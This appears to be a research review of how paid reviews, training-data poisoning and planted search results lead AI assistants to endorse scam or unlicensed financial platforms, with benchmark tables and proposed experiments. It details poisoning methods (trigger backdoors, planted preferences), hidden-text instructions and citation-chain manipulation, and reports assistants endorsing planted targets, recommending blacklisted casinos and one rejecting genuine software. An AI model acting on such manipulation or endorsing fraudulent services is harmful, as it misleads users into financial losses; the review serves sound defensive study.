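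Writing a site's address into a program is also different from judging whether the company is legitimate. The audit came close to testing such judgments because some of the original prompts asked about trading and investment sites. One asked how to open a free account on a platform called Immediate Avapro, but the researchers removed it because opening an account is not a programming task. *Scam2Prompt* therefore gives good reason to think that promotional text from scam sites affects models, but it does not measure how often a model would call such a site legitimate.

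### What 250 documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that it takes about 250 planted documents to give a model a hidden behaviour. The experiment does not support the conclusion some people have drawn from it, that 250 web pages can make a model believe anything.

Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it.

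The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were still enough. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers got a similar result with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, although that effect slowly faded when they continued training on clean text.

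Teaching a model a belief about the world differs from teaching it to respond to a trigger phrase in several ways. No other document in the corpus contained the trigger phrase, so nothing contradicted what the planted documents taught. If somebody published 250 pages claiming that a major bank had closed, the corpus would also contain an enormous amount of text written as if the bank were open. A belief also has to show up in answers to many differently worded questions, whereas the trigger was always the same. And the planted documents went straight into the training data, while a promoter's pages would first have to get past the filters.

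Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They say more complex behaviours may need more documents.

Like the experiment's trigger phrase, an invented platform name may appear in few documents except the planted ones, so the result is more worrying for a name like Arbionis than for a well-known bank. But the number of paid reviews needed to make a model call a platform legitimate could be smaller than 250, because the claim is simple, or larger, because the model has to apply it in many different conversations.

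### Planting a preference

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) came closer to the problem of paid reviews by planting preferences that needed no trigger. They wrote imaginary conversations in which a user asks, for example, whether HP or Epson printers are more reliable, and the assistant always picks HP. They did this for 50 pairs of products, choosing the favourite at random, and for 50 factual comparisons, always favouring the wrong answer. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that included these conversations, then gave the models ordinary post-training.

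The planted preferences still had a measurable effect afterwards. When the researchers asked one model whether Texas is larger than California, it said Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

The amount of planted text was large, at 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million of 100 billion tokens, but it covered many comparisons. If the researchers divided it evenly among 50 or 100 comparisons, each received one or two million tokens, or roughly 700 to 1,300 pages at 1,500 tokens a page. A determined promoter could publish that many pages, especially with AI-written text, though it might not be worthwhile for a name that will change within a year.

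Two features of the experiment made success easier than it would be for a promoter. The researchers planted text written as questions to an assistant, the same format they used for testing, whereas a web review is an article. They also counted an attack as successful if the model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the alternative. A model could meet that criterion and still warn the user to be careful in a real conversation.

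### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false articles in The Pile, a public training corpus. TechSpot reports that they picked 60 medical topics and had GPT-3.5 write the articles. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on the chosen topics. They later tried much smaller amounts and still found an effect when they replaced only 0.001% of all training tokens.

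That effect was modest. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at the lowest dose contained incorrect information. But a model trained on clean text also makes medical mistakes, so the increase is a better measure of the false articles' effect.

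The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the corruption. The same could easily happen with trading platforms, since general knowledge tests are unlikely to cover them.

The study suggests that false claims can have some effect even when most of the evidence is against them. The Pile contained over 14 million references to the chosen topics, including accurate articles that contradicted the false ones. A new platform may have no accurate articles to contradict its promotional reviews. However, the researchers measured harmful content in general, so their results don't show that a model learned any particular claim. We can't use their 2,000 articles to estimate how many reviews would make a model describe Arbionis as trustworthy.

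It is also unclear how the number of articles needed for an attack would change with a larger corpus. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model with two trillion training tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that the number of articles must grow with the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that it does not have to, but they tested triggers, not false claims. If their finding also holds for false claims, 40,000 is a large overestimate.

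The team also looked at how false articles might get into a corpus. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the team work, they hid fake articles in a page's code, invisible to visitors, where a crawler might collect them. As a defence, the team built software that checks a model's answers against a database of medical facts, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. For a trading platform, the closest equivalent to that database is a regulator's register or warning list.

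### Learning the pattern instead of the name

Platform names change so often that users may seldom ask a model about one named in its training data. The reviews could still affect its answers. A model trained on enough of them might learn that a favourable verdict usually follows the question "Is it a scam?", whatever the platform's name. It could then give a favourable verdict on a platform that opened after the model's training ended.

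None of these studies tested this hypothesis. It is more plausible because, according to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues' models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles had not mentioned. But it may be wrong, because consumer advice sites often answer the same question by saying that the platform is a scam, and developers use post-training to make assistants more careful about investments.

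### Tracing an endorsement to its source

Together, these studies make it likely that paid reviews can influence a model, but none has traced a model's endorsement of a financial service to paid reviews in its training data. *Scam2Prompt* infers that malicious addresses came from training, and in the other experiments researchers planted the text themselves.

Tracing a model's answer to particular promotional pages is difficult, partly because most AI companies do not publish their training data. Even finding a glowing review of a platform in the training data would not prove that the review caused the model's answer. The model might label any unfamiliar platform legitimate, or its answer might depend on how the user phrased the question. Influence functions estimate how much each training document affected an answer. They can help researchers identify suspicious pages, but the estimates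 are approximate. A more convincing test is to retrain the model without those pages and see whether its answer changes.

A cheaper first experiment could use invented names:

1. Make up 100 platform names that appear nowhere in the corpus, and assign them at random to five groups of 20.
2. Write 10, 50, 250 or 1,000 differently worded reviews for each name in four of the groups, and none for the fifth.
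3. Put the reviews through the normal cleaning steps and record how many survive.
4. Train one model on the corpus with the reviews and another on the same corpus without them, and give both the same post-training.
5. Ask both models about every name, in many different wordings and with web search switched off.

Because the groups are random, a higher endorsement rate for names with more reviews would be an effect of the reviews. The 20 names without reviews would test the pattern hypothesis. If the first model endorsed those names more often than the second did, it must have learned something general from reviews of other platforms. Researchers could repeat the experiment, adding one regulator's warning for some names, to see how many favourable reviews it takes to outweigh the warning.

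The experiment would need 26,200 reviews, or about 39 million tokens at 1,500 tokens each. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, and each run took 183 hours of high-end GPU time. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $550 per model. Models that small might answer too poorly to be useful, so the experiment might need larger, more expensive ones.

Even a clear result would only show that such reviews can produce endorsements. To trace a real endorsement, researchers would need a model with a public training corpus, such as the OLMo models that Zhang and colleagues started from. They could find a platform that the model endorses without searching, remove the paid reviews of it from the corpus, and retrain the model. If the endorsement disappeared, but remained when they instead removed the same number of unrelated pages, they would have traced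 it to the reviews.

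## How does a search assistant turn paid pages into a recommendation?

A search assistant can endorse a platform that was absent from its model's training data. It turns the question into search queries, receives a ranked list of pages, reads their titles and extracts, opens some of the pages and writes a single answer. Each step loses information, and disclosures, ownership and dates are among the easiest details to lose.

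Researchers can observe some of these steps directly. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser as it answered up to 80 questions, usually 20 times each. They compared four versions of ChatGPT between March and July 2026. OpenAI withdrew two of the four before the researchers had finished.

### From question to answer

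ChatGPT almost never searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.5 Instant, the newest version in the study, ran an average of 1.45 searches per answer, and none repeated the question word for word. Rewriting a question can drop details that matter. For about 70% of its answers to Chinese questions, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English. If it did the same with a Swedish question, it could miss a warning that the regulator had published only in Swedish. The search could also leave out the Dublin customer's country, so ChatGPT might not check the Irish central bank.

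Slower versions search more. GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged nearly 12 searches in about three rounds, and more than half of the later searches targeted a particular website. That should make it more likely to reach a regulator's list, though Jiang and colleagues did not establish that the extra searches found better sources. The model went beyond one round for only 11% of factual questions, compared with 74% of requests for recommendations. "Is Arbionis legit?" looks like a factual question, so it might get only one round.

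GPT-5.5 Instant's searches returned about 23 main results, but its answers cited only 6.5 pages, including supporting pages attached to its links. About 45% of the pages that turned up for a question appeared in only one of its 20 runs, and under 8% appeared in at least 14. Two people who ask about the same platform may therefore get answers based on mostly different pages. Websites recurred more consistently across runs than individual pages did, which favours a publisher with many similar reviews.

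*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed the same questions daily for 90 days and found that the pages assistants retrieve do not follow ordinary search rankings. A site penalised by Google, as Techopedia was, may therefore still appear in an assistant's answers. The paper also cites earlier evidence that assistants strongly favour third-party pages over a brand's own, which would help paid reviews.

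The model sees limited information about each result. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* describes a test system in which each result consists of an address, a title, an extract and, where available, the page's text. There is no field for the page's owner, its date or who paid for it, so a review of Arbionis from before the Swedish warning could look the same as one from after it. Jiang and colleagues found that 17% of cited extracts had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of uncited ones. Longer extracts may give the model enough to write from, but the kinds of site that have them may also be more likely to be cited for other reasons.

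Paid content often carries no disclosure. Mathur and colleagues found in 2018 that only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest had one, according to *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026). When a page does have a disclosure, an assistant can remove it by trimming the page after opening it. In their tests for *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) cut each page at 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

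Other systems cut more text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) describe three open-source research agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. One of them, Co-STORM, joins the text of all the pages it has found and keeps 1,000 words per turn. Another, OmniThink, divides pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three most similar to the section it is writing. This method could keep a review's verdict and drop its disclosure, because a heading like "Is Aivora Trade a scam?" is much closer to a user's question than a sentence about "our collaboration with Botaratrex" is.

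Finally, the model combines the remaining text into one answer in its own words. It might write that "reviewers describe Arbionis as legitimate", which is true of the pages but leaves out that the reviews share whole paragraphs. To check, a user has to open several of the linked pages and compare them.

### Ten reviews or one?

Suppose an assistant finds ten favourable reviews of an unfamiliar platform. They should affect its recommendation more if ten people assessed the platform than if one person paid for all ten pages.

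A hypothetical example shows how large the difference is. If 10% of platforms like this one are legitimate, the starting odds that the platform is legitimate are 1 to 9, or about 0.111. If a reviewer praises 40% of legitimate platforms and 25% of the others, a favourable review is 1.6 times as likely for a legitimate platform. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each independent favourable review multiplies the odds by 1.6.

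- If ten reviewers reached their verdicts independently, the odds become 0.111 × 1.6¹⁰, or about 12.2. The chance that the platform is legitimate rises to 92%.
- If all ten reviews go back to one reviewer, the odds become 0.111 × 1.6, or about 0.178. The chance rises to 15%.
- If the reviews are paid advertising and equally likely for either kind of platform, the multiplier is 1 and the chance stays at 10%.

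The error grows with every review. An assistant that wrongly treats the reviews as independent would reach 31% after three and 54% after five, so a promoter can make up for weak reviews by publishing more of them.

For most paid reviews, 10% is probably the right estimate of the chance that the platform is legitimate, and it may be too high. If 30% of legitimate platforms buy reviews but 60% of the others do, finding bought reviews should lower the chance from 10% to about 5%. An assistant can't apply this reasoning unless it knows the reviews were bought.

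Many reviews are only partly independent. Two affiliates might both try a platform, for example, but read each other's pages first. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula: *k* reports whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide here. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviews are worth 1.8 independent ones, and the chance rises to about 21%. A thousand reviews would be worth slightly less than two.

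### SearchGEO: planting pages in the results

Chen, Ren and colleagues built a test called SearchGEO to measure how often planted pages lead models to endorse something. It uses 44 requests for recommendations, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, they chose something to promote, such as an invented product, and had a model write pages in its favour. When one of the 13 tested models ran a search, their software returned ten Google results, with the top one or top three replaced by planted pages.

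The researchers also ran every question without planted pages. After they corrected one judging error, none of the models endorsed a target in any of those 572 runs, so the planted pages caused the endorsements in the other runs.

The researchers used five kinds of manipulation and tried one of them, hidden text, in two versions. The table shows how often each led to an endorsement:

| Manipulation | All questions, 13 models | Finance questions, 13 models | All questions, Gemini 3 Flash |
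|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions to the model | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text with false facts | 2.4% | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| An extract that the page itself does not support | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| One page that poses as an authority | 14.2% | 2.1% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 10.5% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another in a chain | 37.2% | 18.2% | 65.9% |

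Technical tricks mostly failed, and false evidence in ordinary-looking pages worked best. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden false facts succeeded eight times as often as instructions hidden in the same places.

Most models endorsed the target more often when the pages formed a citation chain than when they were separate. In the chain, a review cited a supposed authority and a forum post cited both. It was clear from the text that the three verdicts had one origin, which should have made the deception easier to spot, but most models apparently treated each citation as further support. Several of them may need an authority as well as agreement before they recommend an unfamiliar name.

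### Which models endorsed the targets?

The success rate depended more on the model than on the subject or the type of manipulation. Overall, it ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The finance columns below count cases out of 66 for each model. An answer counts as "shifted" if it did not endorse the target but moved at least 0.3 towards it on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same model's answer without planted pages.

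| Model | Endorsed, all questions | Endorsed, finance | Shifted only, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 1 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 2 | 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 1 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 0 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 1 | 5 |
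| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 16 | 3 |

The models endorsed the target less often in finance than in most other subjects. They did so in 45 of 858 finance cases, or 5.2%, compared with 13.4% of all cases. The three Gemini models accounted for 31 of the 45 endorsements.

Counting only endorsements understates the effect on finance answers. Another 75 answers shifted towards the target without endorsing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed only one financial target but shifted towards the target in 14 other cases. Such an answer might list the invented fund as one option among several, with a caveat, which could be enough to persuade a user who already wants to invest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead became more cautious about finance when the results contained planted pages.

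Some of these shifts may be noise in the scoring. Hidden instructions almost never worked, so the 2.5% of unendorsed answers that shifted with them, across all subjects, roughly indicates how often scores differ by chance. With the citation chain, 15.0% shifted, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The most resistant models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the others, though in a side test it also rejected genuine software. GPT-5.4 mini searched little and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. That works for questions about index funds but would help less with a newly invented trading platform. In another side test, the same model accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons for AI agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, at nearly five searches per case, but endorsed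 more targets than either of the other two.

### Different-looking pages and exact copies

The researchers next tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages. The model endorsed the target in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single authoritative page two or three times made almost no difference. Moving the pages from the top of the results to the middle or bottom had no statistically significant effect.

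Gemini 3 Flash therefore gave extra copies little weight but counted pages that looked different as further evidence. This was the independence error, because all the pages for a question promoted the same target and came from the same research team. The copied page and the distinct pages were different kinds of manipulation, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that a promoter gains more from a forum post, a news article and a review than from three copies of one review, and removing exact duplicates from the results would not stop this.

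In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that other models prefer some kinds of source to others, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources can reverse the preference. Repetition had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but this may not hold for other models or other ways of presenting the copies.

The way software divides up text can change a model's conclusion. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words from one source, either as a single record or as four. Dividing the text raised the models' support for the answer the text favoured by 10 to 33 percentage points. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of slots and the input length constant.

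When Liu and colleagues merged passages from four separate sources into one record, support fell by 9 to 32 points. A search tool that treated all favourable reviews as one source would therefore stop a promoter from gaining support by multiplying pages, but it would also discount four honest reviewers who had each done their own test.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a message's claimed source changes how much weight a model gives it, whether or not the claim is verified. The paper also found that models adopt errors more readily when they already consider the wrong answer plausible. Both tendencies may make a model more likely to accept a review that calls an unfamiliar platform a normal, regulated broker.

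### How far the SearchGEO results apply

SearchGEO guaranteed that the model would see the planted pages. A real promoter has to get pages into the search results first, so 31.4% is not the chance that a typical question to Gemini 3 Flash will produce a bad recommendation. Getting pages into the results could be difficult for a well-known subject like index funds, but it may be easy for an invented platform name.

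The questions in SearchGEO also differed from "Is X legit?". An assistant asked for a good retirement fund can give a sound answer without mentioning the planted fund, but an assistant asked about Arbionis has to say something about it. At least seven of the ten results in SearchGEO were real pages, whereas a search for a new platform might return ten promotional ones. The low finance rate is therefore weak evidence that assistants would handle a question about a new platform well.

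GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each answer endorsed the target, although it was also one of the 13 models tested and had written the first drafts of the planted pages. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and agreed with every verdict, but the researchers did not repeat all the judgments. A recommendation counted as an endorsement even if it carried a disclaimer such as "consult a financial adviser". That seems reasonable, since such disclaimers are so common that many readers ignore them. About 30% of the stored results contained only an extract, so models sometimes had less genuine text to compare with the planted pages than they would on the live web.

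Asking a model to check its own work might not help much. On the consumer technology questions, the models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate judge that was not told about the manipulation gave them 0.30. A warning in the prompt reduced endorsements but did not eliminate them.

### SafeSearch: one bad page among good ones

SafeSearch produced much higher failure rates with less planted material. Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to the end of five genuine results and tested 17 models. Their 300 cases covered five risks, including advertising that leads an assistant to recommend a product regardless of quality. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer from a single search, it gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of all cases and 92.8% of the advertising cases. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could choose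 its own searches.

The rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected their cases. They kept a case only if the planted page had already misled Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which left 60 of 192 draft advertising cases. A separate experiment with new advertising cases shows how much such selection matters. GPT-5 mini failed 30.9% of the cases that had misled a low-effort version of the same model, compared with 6.2% of the cases that had misled only Qwen3-8B. The percentages are useful for comparing models on the same cases, but they don't show how often an assistant fails in normal use.

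The search method made a large difference. GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate was 90.5% when the system searched once for the user's exact words, 77.8% when the model could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a research system that broke the question into parts. The newer versions of ChatGPT in Jiang and colleagues' study never searched in the first way. The setup that produced the 77.8% rate is probably closer to how a modern assistant works, although the model itself is old.

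More searching helped, but only when the researchers required it. When GPT-4.1 mini was allowed up to nine searches, it often stopped early and failed about 74% of the time. When it had to make all nine, the failure rate fell to 37%. But the one planted page appeared in only one round of searching, so every further search brought in genuine material. If a promoter has written most of the pages about a name, further searches may just find more of them.

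To see how often ordinary searches return poor pages, Dong and colleagues also had a model invent 1,000 plausible queries and classify the 8,933 top results from Google. The model identified 4.3% as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow, keyword-filled articles to attract search traffic. In a separate test of 1,000 health questions, switching on search changed Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky treatment. These figures make the threat more plausible, although neither test was about financial reviews.

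Dong and colleagues also explain the cryptocurrency theft behind *Scam2Prompt* differently. They say ChatGPT got the scam address from an unreliable GitHub page it found by searching, not from training data. If so, the problem would need a different remedy.

### Thirteen words on Reddit

A promoter can sometimes advertise a product without having a website. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested the effect of adding a short promotional comment to a page that research agents already use. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o mini, and found the public discussion page that came up most often for each agent and topic. They then used software to add about 13 words praising an invented product or service to that page's search extract, leaving the live web unchanged.

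| Agent | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports that named the product | Named it when the page was retrieved | The same, for crypto investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 30.0% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% | 22.2% |

The comment was so effective partly because the agents saw little else from the page. Reddit blocks simple attempts to download its pages, so the agents had only an extract of about 25 words, to which the researchers added 13. The researchers also tested whole discussions with a longer comment, of about 130 words, added at the end. Agents that retrieved one of these discussions still named the product in 30% to 53% of their reports, even though the planted comment made up less than 4% of the text they had retrieved.

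Whoever planted the comment did not need to know the user's question, because the same few pages kept coming up for differently worded questions on a topic. One comment could therefore affect many answers. This works best on subjects that people discuss a lot. On weight-loss supplements, none of the agents retrieved the chosen page.

Cryptocurrency was one of the harder topics to manipulate, which fits the low finance rates in SearchGEO. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to treat an unknown coin as suspect than an unknown roadside assistance company. When the three agents had retrieved the page, they named the roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of their reports. But each topic had only about 16 questions, so one or two reports could change a percentage considerably.

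These figures also use a looser standard than SearchGEO's, because they count any report that contains the product's name. The researchers did not test commercial agents this way because they would have had to post false comments on the live web. Instead, they counted how often the agents cited sites where the public can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Such sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. Google's agent therefore appears more exposed, though OpenAI's may read such pages without citing them.

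The headline of Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* overstates the experiment, because the planted products were invented and nobody lost money. The article also quotes Reddit, which says it has fought spam and manipulation for two decades and has begun asking suspicious accounts to verify that they are human.

### Do newer models count sources better?

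Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini are two generations behind OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and Anthropic has followed Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5. A successor isn't necessarily much safer, though. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash endorsed fewer SearchGEO targets overall than Gemini 3 Flash, but it endorsed more with the citation chain (75.0% compared with 65.9%).

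Two experiments directly tested whether more recent models take account of shared sources. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which sources disagreed. They varied whether reports rested on the same or separate evidence, and measured how much each model's choice changed. The change was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 55 for Claude Opus 4.7, but under 1 point for GPT-6 Sol.

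GPT-6 Sol relied on reputation instead. When the researchers swapped the sources' records of past accuracy, its choice switched every time. Relying on reputation could lead it to trust a regulator over an unknown review site, but that doesn't help when none of the sites has a record. The scenarios had no single correct answer, so the results show what influenced each model, not which reasoned best. Several other models correctly identified the more reliable source when asked but hardly used that knowledge in their decisions.

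Shao and colleagues did have correct answers to compare with. Each problem had two sources with three reports apiece. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how closely the reports from one source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source counted as three separate pieces of evidence if they were unrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and one if they were copies.

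The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. When the reports were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse. They got worse by almost exactly as much as a perfect model's answers would have under the same rule, so both models were evidently close to the correct probabilities beforehand. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were unrelated and better when they were copies.

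The best recent models can therefore do the arithmetic if someone tells them how the reports are related. But a search assistant that finds ten reviews of Arbionis isn't told how they are related. It has to work out from the pages whether one person paid for them all, and it often sees only extracts that leave out the evidence.

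## Do public assistants vouch for fraudulent or unlicensed services?

The experiments with planted pages show that models can endorse an unfamiliar service because of what they read about it. But the experiments don't measure how often ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude does this when someone asks about a real trading platform. A direct test would ask the assistants about names on regulators' warning lists. Nobody appears to have published one, so the evidence from finance is mostly single cases. The larger tests cover unlicensed casinos, invented products, and fake shops or login pages.

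### Single cases from finance

The closest case to an assistant repeating a paid review is in Sircles' *Bit Alora 500*, a 2024 blog post about a trading platform that advertises a success rate of around 85%. The blogger presents a summary of the kind a language model would write after a simple web search. It lists several red flags, such as unverified win rates and a lack of detail about the team, but also includes the claim that "some reviews label it as legitimate". It refers readers to Coin Insider, the site that gave four different platforms the same five ratings, for more analysis. When the blogger complained about Coin Insider, ChatGPT agreed that it might repeat a source that ranks highly or gives detailed explanations.

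Much of the summary is sensible, and it isn't an endorsement. But it would have suited an affiliate, because it advises the reader to "start with minimal investments", and even a minimal first deposit can earn a commission. It also sends the reader to a site with sign-up forms. This is only an anecdote, though. The blogger doesn't give the question or the model's version, and introduces the summary as something a model would "probably" produce. The post also doesn't establish that Bit Alora 500 is fraudulent.

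Assistants also make mistakes about regulation that may have nothing to do with promotion. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* describes a test in which chatbots advised beginners on cryptocurrency. ChatGPT got the highest overall score, 82 out of 100, and Grok ranked lowest for following local laws. When asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in 2026, Claude said the exchange Binance was registered with the FCA, although Binance had been under orders since 2021 to stop regulated activities in Britain. A beginner could easily take such an answer as official approval. But the model could have muddled what it learned in training from years of writing about Binance, so the error is weak evidence about the effect of paid reviews.

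Even a case with a large loss can be impossible to check afterwards. The user who reported losing about $2.1 million had asked ChatGPT where to exchange one cryptocurrency token for another, according to InternetUA. He followed the link it gave him, connected his wallet and approved a transaction that gave the site unlimited access to his tokens. The thieves took about 1.9 million tokens within seconds. A researcher later checked ChatGPT's answers in several languages and reported that the link no longer appeared. OpenAI may have removed it, or ChatGPT may have given it only rarely.

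### Paying to shape what investors read

In China, some companies pay to influence what assistants tell investors. Listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings announcements, according to an industry executive cited by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin in August 2026. The vendors ask the assistants the questions that investors are likely to ask and record the answers. They then write material that supports the company's preferred account and publish it on the platforms where assistants look for information. They charge roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month. Clients use the service to bury bad coverage of themselves and to spread damaging information about competitors.

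The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an assistant about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. There is some reason to doubt this sales promise. When Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question 20 times, most of the pages it found varied from run to run, though Chinese assistants may be more consistent. Paid material about a listed company also has to compete with official filings and professional analysts. If the vendors can deliver even half of what they promise for a listed company, they should find the same work easier for an invented platform name.

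Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) described an earlier Chinese case in which people posted false stories online about companies' deals with the AI developer DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's own chatbot repeated them. The rumours drove up share prices, and by 21 February 2025 twelve listed companies had denied having such a deal. The chatbot's contribution is hard to judge because investors could read the same stories elsewhere.

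### How a warning-list test could work

Regulators have already done the hardest part of a warning-list test, deciding which names to include. Finanstilsynet's entry for Trader AI gives the name, a web address, the country that issued the warning and a link to the original notice. Because several sites can share a name, testers would have to ask about the name alone and about the name with its web address, and score the answers separately.

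The test would need three groups of names:

| Group | Names | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that a regulator recently added to its warning list | 200 | Mentions the warning, or at least advises against depositing |
| Small firms that the regulator has authorised | 200 | Confirms the authorisation |
| Invented names that appear nowhere on the web | 100 | Admits that there is nothing to go on |

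The test needs authorised firms because an assistant could otherwise get a perfect score by calling every unfamiliar firm suspicious. The testers could use fresh accounts, state the user's country and ask five assistants "Is X legit?" four times for each of the 500 names, which would produce 10,000 answers. People who didn't know which group a name came from would then sort the answers into endorsements, warnings and admissions of uncertainty. If an assistant endorsed 10% of the 200 firms with warnings against them, the margin of error would be about ±4 percentage points. Repeating the questions would show how much the answers vary, but substantially reducing the margin of error would require more names.

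Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a test that starts from a regulator's warning list leaves out the period before the first warning. This makes assistants look safer than they were for a platform's first customers. Researchers could instead collect new platform names from paid review pages each week, ask the assistants about them immediately and save the answers, then check a year later which platforms regulators had warned about.

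Researchers could use the same records to test whether paid reviews caused the endorsements. They would save every page an assistant opened, then give those pages back to the model with and without the paid reviews. As a control, they would also test a version that kept the paid reviews but removed an equal number of other pages. If endorsements fell only when the paid reviews were missing, the reviews were responsible. The experiment would not require anyone to publish false pages, because promoters have already published many.

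### Unlicensed casinos

The closest large tests concern online casinos, which, like trading platforms, need a licence from a national regulator and often find customers through affiliates. An unlicensed casino may still pay its winners, so these tests measure whether assistants recommend unlicensed services, not whether they recommend fraudulent ones.

*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes the broadest test. Over two weeks, reporters from Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, questioned seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude and Le Chat) in ten European countries, in the national languages. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no European licence. European regulators had blacklisted or fined dozens of those sites.

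That figure combines two different kinds of question. Some prompts asked for a way round a safeguard, such as casinos that don't check identity or don't take part in Gamstop, the British scheme that lets people with a gambling problem block their own access. Every licensed British casino has to take part in Gamstop, so a request for the "top 10 online casinos not on Gamstop" is a request for unlicensed casinos. All seven chatbots recommended sites that might get round the scheme. Grok, Meta AI and Gemini named unlicensed operators in all ten countries in reply to such questions. These answers are harmful, but the chatbots were giving users what they asked for, not mistaking unlicensed casinos for licensed ones.

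Other prompts asked only for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT listed ten casinos that it said had "remarkable features", all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria. These prompts are much closer to asking whether a trading platform is legitimate, because the user gave no sign of wanting an unlicensed service.

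The reporters published no separate rate for the ordinary questions, and the overall figure is consistent with a wide range of rates. If half the prompts asked for a way round a safeguard and all of those produced unlicensed sites, the rate for ordinary questions would be 50%. If three quarters of the prompts asked for one, the rate could be close to zero. The Greek and Austrian answers show only that the rate wasn't zero.

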